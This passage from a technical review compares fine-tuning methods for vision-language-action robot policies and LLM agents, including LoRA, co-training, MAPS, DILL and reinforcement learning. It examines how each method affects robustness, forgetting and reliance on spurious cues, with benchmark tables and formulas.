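The two columns still measure different abilities. Prismatic had to describe a position, while OpenVLA had to move to it, and a policy can recognize a traffic sign without using it to guide the arm. Other evidence from the same study is mixed. In two-dimensional plots of the models' internal states, the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife" formed separate clusters in Prismatic but overlapped in OpenVLA. But when Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 further demonstrations, a simple classifier could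 identify the contents of photographs from OpenVLA's visual features almost as well as before (77.5% against 79.9%). That comparison starts from OpenVLA after its main robot training, so it can't show what that training removed.

### Keeping the task but losing its robustness

A policy can also become more brittle while retaining everything its engineers test. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained π0 on the ten tasks in each LIBERO group, one at a time. To prevent forgetting, they stored 1,000 frames from each finished task and drew half of every later training batch from this store.

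They tested each task under ordinary conditions and under the LIBERO-Plus changes, such as a new camera position or different lighting. Let $s_{k,i}$ be the success rate on task $i$ after training on task $k$. With $N$ tasks, the forgetting of task $i$ is

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N-i}\sum_{k=i+1}^{N}\left(s_{i,i} - s_{k,i}\right)$$

If success on a task is 60% just after training on it, then 20% and 10% after the next two tasks, the forgetting over those two tasks is 45 points. A negative value means that later training helped. The averages for each group, in per cent and percentage points, are:

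| Task group | Ordinary success when new | Altered success when new | Ordinary forgetting | Altered forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79 | 52 | 2.6 | 40 |
| Object | 91 | 64 | −0.5 | 48 |
| Goal | 72 | 47 | −1.7 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 56 | 18 | −3.6 | 16 |

π0 maintained nearly all of its success rate under ordinary conditions, but under altered conditions the rate often fell to around zero after the policy was trained on one or two more tasks. The drop looks smaller in LIBERO-10 only because the success rate there was so low to begin with.

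The stored frames all came from ordinary conditions, so training on them reinforced the old tasks but not the ability to cope with change. Even late in training, the policy could often handle altered conditions in the task it had just learned while failing under the same kinds of change in older ones, because the "when new" figures are averages over all ten tasks and are too high to be explained by the first few alone. The failures on older tasks therefore don't show that the policy lost a general ability to handle unfamiliar images.

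To see whether the necessary information had disappeared, Ruiz and colleagues trained simple linear models to read the positions of the gripper and the object from π0's internal features. Linear models trained on ordinary scenes worked on those scenes but failed on altered ones. New linear models trained on altered scenes recovered much of the accuracy, so the positions were evidently still present, but in a form that the first models could not use. The image encoder's features changed little during training, while the network that produces movements seemed to change most.

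This resembles the feature distortion in Kumar and colleagues' theory, but the evidence is correlational. It comes from one model and a single training run per task group, and a few test conditions had only four scenes. Ruiz and colleagues also didn't train the same network without pretraining, so part of the lost robustness may have come from the robot demonstrations rather than the web.

### Do lost answers mean lost protection?

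If question-answering measured the protection that pretraining gives, the models that answer best after fine-tuning should also cope best with unfamiliar conditions. Jiang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B in three ways: by updating all its weights, by LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, and by their own method, GSE, which likewise trains only a small set of added weights. They then tested the policies on LIBERO-Plus and on a real arm with changes in lighting, wording, clutter or tablecloth. The scores are in per cent:

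| Model | RealWorldQA | LIBERO-Plus | Real arm, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights updated | 33.7 | 74.9 | 65.8 |
| LoRA | 69.8 | 69.2 | 61.7 |
| GSE | 70.1 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| π0.5 | 2.7 | not in this comparison | 74.2 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA kept almost all of the original model's answers but produced a worse policy than updating all the weights. The difference on the real arm is small enough to be chance, but the difference on LIBERO-Plus is less likely to be, because it has about 10,000 tasks. π0.5 could hardly answer the questions but still beat both policies on the real arm, helped by far more robot training. GSE kept the answers and acted best, so a policy can retain knowledge and act well.

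These scores reflect general skill as well as robustness, since the policy fine-tuned with LoRA may have learned the movements less well. A cleaner test would compare policies that perform equally well in familiar scenes but have forgotten different amounts of pretrained knowledge.

Some of pretraining's benefit appears to survive even when a fine-tuned model can barely answer questions about images correctly. Yu and colleagues built a plain policy on Qwen3-VL-4B, the backbone whose POPE score fell to almost zero, and it succeeded in 55.2% of trials on SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks. Ye and colleagues' policy, which started from random weights, succeeded in 24.8% on the same benchmark. The gap is only a rough guide because the two studies used different training runs, but a policy that retained nothing from pretraining would be unlikely to reach 55.2%.

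Knowledge and robustness can also recover separately. When Kachaev and colleagues kept OpenVLA's features close to those of a frozen vision model during fine-tuning, its success rate rose in 12 of 13 unfamiliar conditions, but it did not recover most of the knowledge of symbols it had lost.

The evidence of a link is better when researchers test the particular knowledge an action needs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with moved objects, blocking the instruction's direct influence on the movement helped π0.5, whose attention still followed object names, but not π0, whose attention had stopped following them during robot training. The two policies differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that an engineer can get a policy to start using knowledge again if training hasn't removed it.

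## Which training methods keep or restore the protection?

The right method depends on which failure needs preventing. Limiting how much fine-tuning changes the pretrained model helps mainly with objects, scenes and wording that are missing from the demonstrations. Varying the scenes, or training a policy to ignore a particular kind of variation, helps more with misleading cues. Letting an agent act and learn from the results can help with both problems, but it also strengthens any shortcut that earns reward.

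### Mixing in general data

In co-training, engineers mix general data, such as questions about photographs, into the fine-tuning data. Changes that make the model worse at answering these questions then raise the training error, so training discourages such changes. In RT-2, co-training helped the largest model much more than a smaller one.

Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, drew half of every training batch from general image-and-text data. They suspected that co-training helps less when robot movements look nothing like text, so they also made the model write each movement as digits, such as 0.0312. In a third change, they kept one vision encoder frozen while another adapted. OpenVLA already has two encoders, so they froze one of them, but π0 has only one, so they gave it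 a frozen copy. These are OpenVLA's success rates in SimplerEnv, in per cent:

| Training | Familiar scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 35.0 | 52.4 |
| Co-training | 51.1 | not tested |
| Movements as digits | 50.3 | not tested |
| Co-training and digits | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| Both, with one of the two encoders frozen | 78.5 | 76.6 |

Co-training worked much better when the movements and the answers shared a format. The scores are weaker evidence of robustness because the original model oddly did better in altered scenes than in familiar ones. Applying all three changes to π0 raised success by about seven points in both kinds of scene, which looks like a general gain in skill.

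Tests with reworded instructions gave clearer evidence. When the task was to pick up a can, paraphrasing the instruction cut the original OpenVLA's success rate from 36.7% to 12.1%, but the version with all three changes only fell from 90.3% to 84.5%. The changes also raised the time per action from 1.5 to 2.3 seconds for OpenVLA and from 0.7 to 1.7 seconds for π0.

### Protecting the backbone from a new action network

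Many VLAs add a separate action network to produce movements. This network starts from random weights, so early in training its errors can send noisy updates into the pretrained backbone. Knowledge insulation blocks these updates. The action network still uses the backbone's features, but its errors change only its own weights. π0.5 uses this method and also trains its backbone on general data.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, think the random start is the deeper problem. A robot recording pairs many images with a single instruction, so an untrained action network can learn to act from the images and ignore the words. They therefore pretrain the action network to predict movements from images alone while the VLM stays frozen. Then they add the instruction and continue training. They tested each combination on a simulated pick-and-place task, with these success rates in per cent:

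| Training | Seen objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| Insulation only | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Action pretraining and insulation | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Action pretraining, no insulation | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

Insulation alone made little difference in three of the tests and made results much worse with new containers. Pretraining the action network helped in every test, with or without insulation. The gains were larger with new objects than with seen ones, though scores for seen objects had little room to rise.

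The evidence on misleading cues is less convincing. When LIBERO-PRO changes the task in a familiar scene, the best version of APT succeeds in about 28% of trials, hardly more than π0.5's 26% in the rerun with the corrected instruction. Pretraining on images alone is also risky because, if each scene in the data always goes with one task, the action network can learn that pairing before it receives any instruction.

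### Low-rank updates and actions written as text

Another way to protect the backbone is to restrict how its weights can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. At rank 64, $B$ and $A$ together contain 512,000, or about 3% as many.

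*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to teach a VLM a skill, such as locating objects in an image, before training the policy on its final tasks. On RoboCasa, a policy built from the unmodified VLM succeeded in 49.5% of trials. Using LoRA to teach the VLM to locate objects raised this to 50.4%, while updating every weight to teach the same skill lowered it to 45.0%.

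LoRA also did better than updating all weights when the intermediate data came from robots (54.0% against 52.0%). The best result, 55.2%, came from two stages of LoRA. The first taught the VLM to locate objects and understand first-person views, and the second trained it on robot recordings. A policy without pretraining scored 20.3%.

These methods don't always combine well. Adding general questions to the robot data raised success from 52.0% to 53.2% when all the weights were updated, but lowered it from 54.0% to 52.4% with LoRA. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of data compete for the few weights that LoRA adds. Their main tests used standard benchmarks, so they show which starting weights produce a more capable policy but give little evidence about robustness. On LIBERO-Plus, which tests robustness, Jiang and colleagues found that a policy fine-tuned with LoRA did worse than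 one with all its weights updated. LoRA may therefore suit an intermediate stage better than the stage in which a policy learns its movements.

*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents the robot's movements as text, which the model already knows, so LoRA has less to change. The model first writes a small step, such as moving to an object, then a rough direction, and finally the distances to move. The researchers also trained a version on the same data with each digit replaced by a rarely used token. Both versions kept most of the original model's ability to answer questions about images.

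However, the two versions performed differently when asked to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who didn't appear in the robot data. The version that wrote ordinary numbers succeeded in 60% of trials, and the other succeeded in 30%. To succeed, the model had to keep its knowledge and also connect it to movements.

This method has practical drawbacks. Choosing actions took a median of 6.1 seconds per cycle, and the robot couldn't rotate its gripper. A separate Gemini model also had to check whether each step was complete. OpenVLA, which was trained on far more robot data, still did best on the simple familiar tasks.

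### MAPS, step by step

MAPS (module-wise proximity scheduling) lets every part of the pretrained model change, but keeps some parts closer to their original weights than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, apply the strongest limit to the early vision layers and gradually relax it towards the language layers. With $n$ layers in order, layer $k$ gets the strength

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{n-1}\right)$$

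With five layers and a maximum of 0.5, the strengths are 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. New parts, such as the action network, have no pretrained weights to stay near, so they train freely.

At each training step, MAPS does the following for every pretrained layer:

1. It makes an ordinary update, which moves the layer's weights from $\theta_{t-1}$ to $\tilde\theta_t$.
2. It checks whether moving back towards the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ would also reduce the training error. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the error, this is the case when $g_t \cdot (\theta_{t-1} - \theta_0)$ is positive. Otherwise, the update stands.
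3. If the check is positive, it calculates how much of the layer's distance from $\theta_0$ the update has just added. If the distance was $d_{t-1}$ before the update and is $d_t$ after it, the share is $r_t = \max(0,\, d_t - d_{t-1})/d_t$.
4. It pulls the weights part of the way back:

$$\theta_t = \tilde\theta_t - \lambda_k r_t(\tilde\theta_t - \theta_0)$$

If an update increases a layer's distance from 1.00 to 1.25, $r_t$ is 0.2. A strength of 1 returns the distance to 1.00, a strength of 0.5 reduces it to 1.125, and a strength of 0 leaves it at 1.25.

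The method's largest reported gain in SimplerEnv was for MiniVLA-OFT, a small VLA. Its success rate rose from 8.9% to 35.8% in altered conditions, but also from 13.5% to 30.0% in familiar ones. On a real arm, the gain was about as large in familiar conditions as in altered ones. The OpenVLA-OFT results are clearer evidence of robustness, because its success rate rose from 8.7% to 17.1% in altered conditions while staying at 23.0% in familiar ones.

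MAPS did little for new tasks. After training on 90 LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.0% of trials on other LIBERO tasks without MAPS and 5.5% with it. None of the four models tested scored above 7%. The method needs no extra data or parameters, but engineers have to choose the maximum strength. Results on individual tasks also sometimes got much worse.

### Should engineers freeze the vision encoder?

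Zhang and colleagues found that VLAs control a robot much worse when their vision encoder stays frozen. But when Huang and colleagues froze both of MiniVLA-OFT's vision encoders, its success rate rose from 13.5% to 20.0% on the standard SimplerEnv tasks and from 8.9% to 15.0% in altered conditions.

The frozen policies in the two studies perform about equally badly, with Zhang and colleagues' scoring between 13% and 26% in this simulator. The fully fine-tuned policies differ much more, scoring 47% to 55% in Zhang and colleagues' study but only 13.5% in the other. Freezing may therefore help when full fine-tuning goes badly and hurt when it goes well. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two studies used different models and training.

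The type of encoder matters too. MiniVLA-OFT uses DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, and a second encoder trained to match images with captions. Freezing only DINOv2 raised success to 30.5% in familiar conditions and 33.6% in altered ones, almost the same as MAPS. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that encoders trained with text miss some fine detail needed for control, since the caption-trained encoder could still adapt. But freezing only the caption-trained encoder worked nearly as well, so the explanation is incomplete.

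With its language layers frozen, MiniVLA-OFT failed every familiar trial, presumably because those layers have to learn to produce movements. On the vision side, Grover and colleagues compromise by freezing only one of two encoders. In OpenVLA, this made almost no difference in familiar scenes but raised success in altered ones by 3.5 points, compared with co-training and digits alone.

### Separating the task from its appearance

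Protecting the pretrained model doesn't change which cues predict the expert's actions. Engineers can change which cues are predictive by collecting more varied demonstrations, as Xing and colleagues did with a third object filmed from both viewpoints. Engineers can also train the policy to rely less on misleading cues, as in task scrubbing for robots, or alter the recordings, as in perturbation-augmented fine-tuning for language agents.

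*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines altered recordings with a change in what the policy learns to predict. The paper's method, DILL, changes the camera angle, background, camera settings or image quality in short clips of robots at work. It then trains one video encoder, the task encoder, to give similar outputs for the same clip with different appearances, and another, the appearance encoder, to give similar outputs for different clips with the same appearance. A penalty discourages overlap between the two encoders' outputs.

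During fine-tuning, the policy learns to use the current image and instruction to predict the task encoder's output for the next few frames. It also learns a description of the present that leaves out what the appearance encoder detects. It bases its movements on the prediction and this description. The two video encoders aren't needed after training.

A crossed test swapped the camera angles that had accompanied two groups of LIBERO tasks. Success and the shortcut rate are both on a scale from 0 to 1:

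| Policy | Crossed success | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning only | 0 | 0.73 |
| Predicts ordinary video features | 0 | 0.65 |
| Predicts the task encoder's output | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Full DILL | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Nearly all the reduction in reliance on the shortcut came from predicting features that leave out appearance. Predicting the future hardly helped by itself, perhaps because ordinary video features still contain the camera angle.

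DILL also averaged 69.1% across four visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, 11.4 points above the next-best model, OpenVLA-OFT. All the models compared used one external camera and no wrist camera. DILL's advantage came from camera changes (68.4% against 10.4%) and image noise (68.7% against 49.9%). OpenVLA-OFT did better with new lighting and backgrounds.

An ordinary policy trained on the same altered clips averaged only 38.2% under the four changes, so the extra data don't explain the result. In unaltered scenes, that policy did just as well as DILL (82.0% against 81.6%).

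OpenVLA-OFT scored 95.3% in those unaltered scenes. Kim and colleagues warn that a policy may lose useful information when it learns to ignore appearance. But the ordinary policy, which did not learn to ignore appearance, scored no better than DILL, so most of the gap with OpenVLA-OFT probably has another cause, such as the underlying model.

On a real robot, DILL raised success in crossed trials from 29.7% to 80.2% and reduced the shortcut rate from 47.2% to zero. A version that predicted the task encoder's output for the present instead of the future did equally well on this test. Predicting the future worked somewhat better (82.0% against 77.2%) under shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, none of which the encoders had trained on.

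The main limitation is that someone must decide in advance which variations don't matter. DILL varies appearance, so it may miss a cue in the objects' layout, the wording of the instructions or the demonstrator's habits.

### Teaching movements before showing images

In *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026) try to prevent visual shortcuts with Latent Interface Training. They first train the action network without images, giving it the instruction, the arm's current state and the position the gripper should reach at the end of the next short sequence of movements. The network can therefore learn how to reach a target before it has visual cues to follow.

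Images come in during the second stage, but only through a set of 100 vectors that sit between the backbone and the action network. The model has to reconstruct the target position from these vectors, which encourages them to keep the spatial information the movement needs. Engineers supply the target position only in training. Each model trained for the same total number of steps with the method as without it. These are the success rates in per cent, before and after adding the method:

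| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 87.8 → 91.8 | 69.0 → 79.7 |
| MolmoAct2 | 93.5 → 94.1 | 63.6 → 71.9 |
| FAST-WAM | 97.6 → 98.1 | 51.4 → 60.6 |
| ImageWAM | 98.1 → 98.4 | 83.0 → 86.9 |

Every action network started from random weights, so these scores aren't comparable with those of the published π0.5. In all four models, success rose more under altered conditions than under ordinary ones. Two models got worse at following reworded instructions, by 2.1 and 0.9 points, but π0.5 improved by 19 points.

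The parts of the method work better together than separately. For MolmoAct2, success on LIBERO-Plus fell from 71.9% to 68.2% without the image-free stage, and to 67.7% when the action network could read the backbone's visual features directly.

Tests on a real robot give weaker support. Success rose by 13 to 17 points under new lighting, camera setups and distractions, but it also rose by 13 points in familiar conditions, so the robot may have become more skilled overall. The study has little direct evidence about cues. In one illustrated case, the original model kept moving towards the old goal after the instruction changed, while the new one turned towards the new goal. A full crossed test would show how often this happens.

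APT's first stage uses images without the instruction, while Latent Interface Training's uses the instruction without images. Both papers report better generalization, so perhaps any sensible pretraining of the action network helps, whichever input it leaves out. However, an image-free first stage without the rest of Latent Interface Training raised MolmoAct2's score by less than two points. Testing both methods on the same model would show how much the choice of input matters.

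### Learning from consequences

Recordings can't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. An agent that acts for itself can find out. In reinforcement learning, the training update has the form

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is one of the agent's own attempts, $s_t$ is what it has seen and done so far, and $R(\tau)$ is the reward at the end. Behavioural cloning makes the expert's actions more likely. Here, the agent's own actions become more likely if they led to a high reward.

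Training a policy by letting it act automatically removes some misleading cues. The dashboard light comes on only after the driver brakes, so a policy that waits for it never brakes and loses reward when a pedestrian steps out. The car's past motion and a language agent's last action also depend on the policy's earlier actions. This may be why information about the car's motion helped Canevaro and colleagues' planner, which learned by driving in simulation, but hurt planners trained only on recordings.

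An agent's policy doesn't affect the camera angle or the background. If every task has its own background in training, the agent can earn the full reward by relying on the background, however long it practises. The training environment still has to include cases where the cue doesn't match the task.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured how far this kind of learning carries over to new situations. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments, then tested them in all five. WebShop, TextCraft and ALFWorld appeared earlier. SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine, and BabyAI involves moving around a grid. These are the scores of the larger model out of 100:

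| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Gains were large when the models were tested in the environment they were trained in, reaching 78.6 points for the smaller model in ALFWorld. Training on easy tasks also helped with hard ones in the same environment. Training the larger model on only easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

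In new environments, the average gain was only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. Skills carried over better when the environments had something in common. Training on SearchQA improved the larger model's searches, which helped it with shopping tasks. Almost nothing helped with ALFWorld, perhaps because its error messages are uninformative.

Training in several environments one after another caused little forgetting. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, the larger model scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly better than with TextCraft training alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them together, although there was sometimes more forgetting on SearchQA and ALFWorld. Sequential training makes an agent competent in more environments, but it still has to train in each one.

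The study doesn't include agents trained by cloning, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning generalizes better than cloning. Lv and colleagues compared the two and found that reinforcement learning had a large advantage in a new domain, but that shift was milder than moving from a grid world to an online shop.

### When the reward strengthens a shortcut

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a shortcut that is a good way to earn reward. Xi and colleagues use GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts at the same task (eight in their case) and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If following a cue and following the task earn the same reward, GRPO doesn't reinforce one over the other. But suppose attempts that use the cue succeed 90% of the time, while attempts that work out the answer succeed 60% of the time. Attempts that use the cue will then be above average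 more often, so the agent will come to rely on the cue.

BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and none of the other environments does. After the larger model was trained on BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The model may have come to depend on the list, as Xi and colleagues conclude. Training on TextCraft first didn't prevent the drop, since adding BabyAI afterwards lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

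This explanation doesn't fit all the results. The same model improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which don't list the valid actions either. Also, the smaller model improved from 15.3 to 28.4 in WebShop after training on BabyAI. A simple test would be to give the BabyAI-trained agent a list of valid actions in WebShop.

The DriveMind experiments are a clearer example of a reward that leaves a shortcut in place, because a model could already earn a high reward by continuing the car's past motion. Rewarding safe driving in scenes that require a sudden stop would encourage the model to use visual information about the road.

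### Matching the method to the failure

The evidence supports different methods for the two failures:

| Approach | Relying on the wrong cue | Meeting a missing situation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the pretrained model | Little direct evidence | Helps with new objects, concepts and wording, but hardly with new movements | Extra tuning, and sometimes slower control |
| Separate the cue from the task | Large gains in crossed tests | Helps mainly with the kinds of change used in training | Someone has to identify the cue or the irrelevant variation |
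| Let the agent act | Helps if following the cue loses reward | Large gains in a familiar environment, small ones in a new one | A safe place to practise and a suitable reward |

Protecting the pretrained model is an unreliable remedy for a misleading cue. As in the two-feature example, it helps only if the model already relies more on the cause than on the cue. An engineer can use a crossed test to check which one the model relies on before choosing a method.

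A method can also succeed without restoring what pretraining provided. DILL learns to separate the task from its appearance using encoders trained on robot clips, so the improvement may depend little on the backbone's web data. Testing this would require training the same policy with DILL from both pretrained and random backbone weights. If the gain were similar in both cases, DILL would be adding a new form of protection rather than restoring what web pretraining provided.
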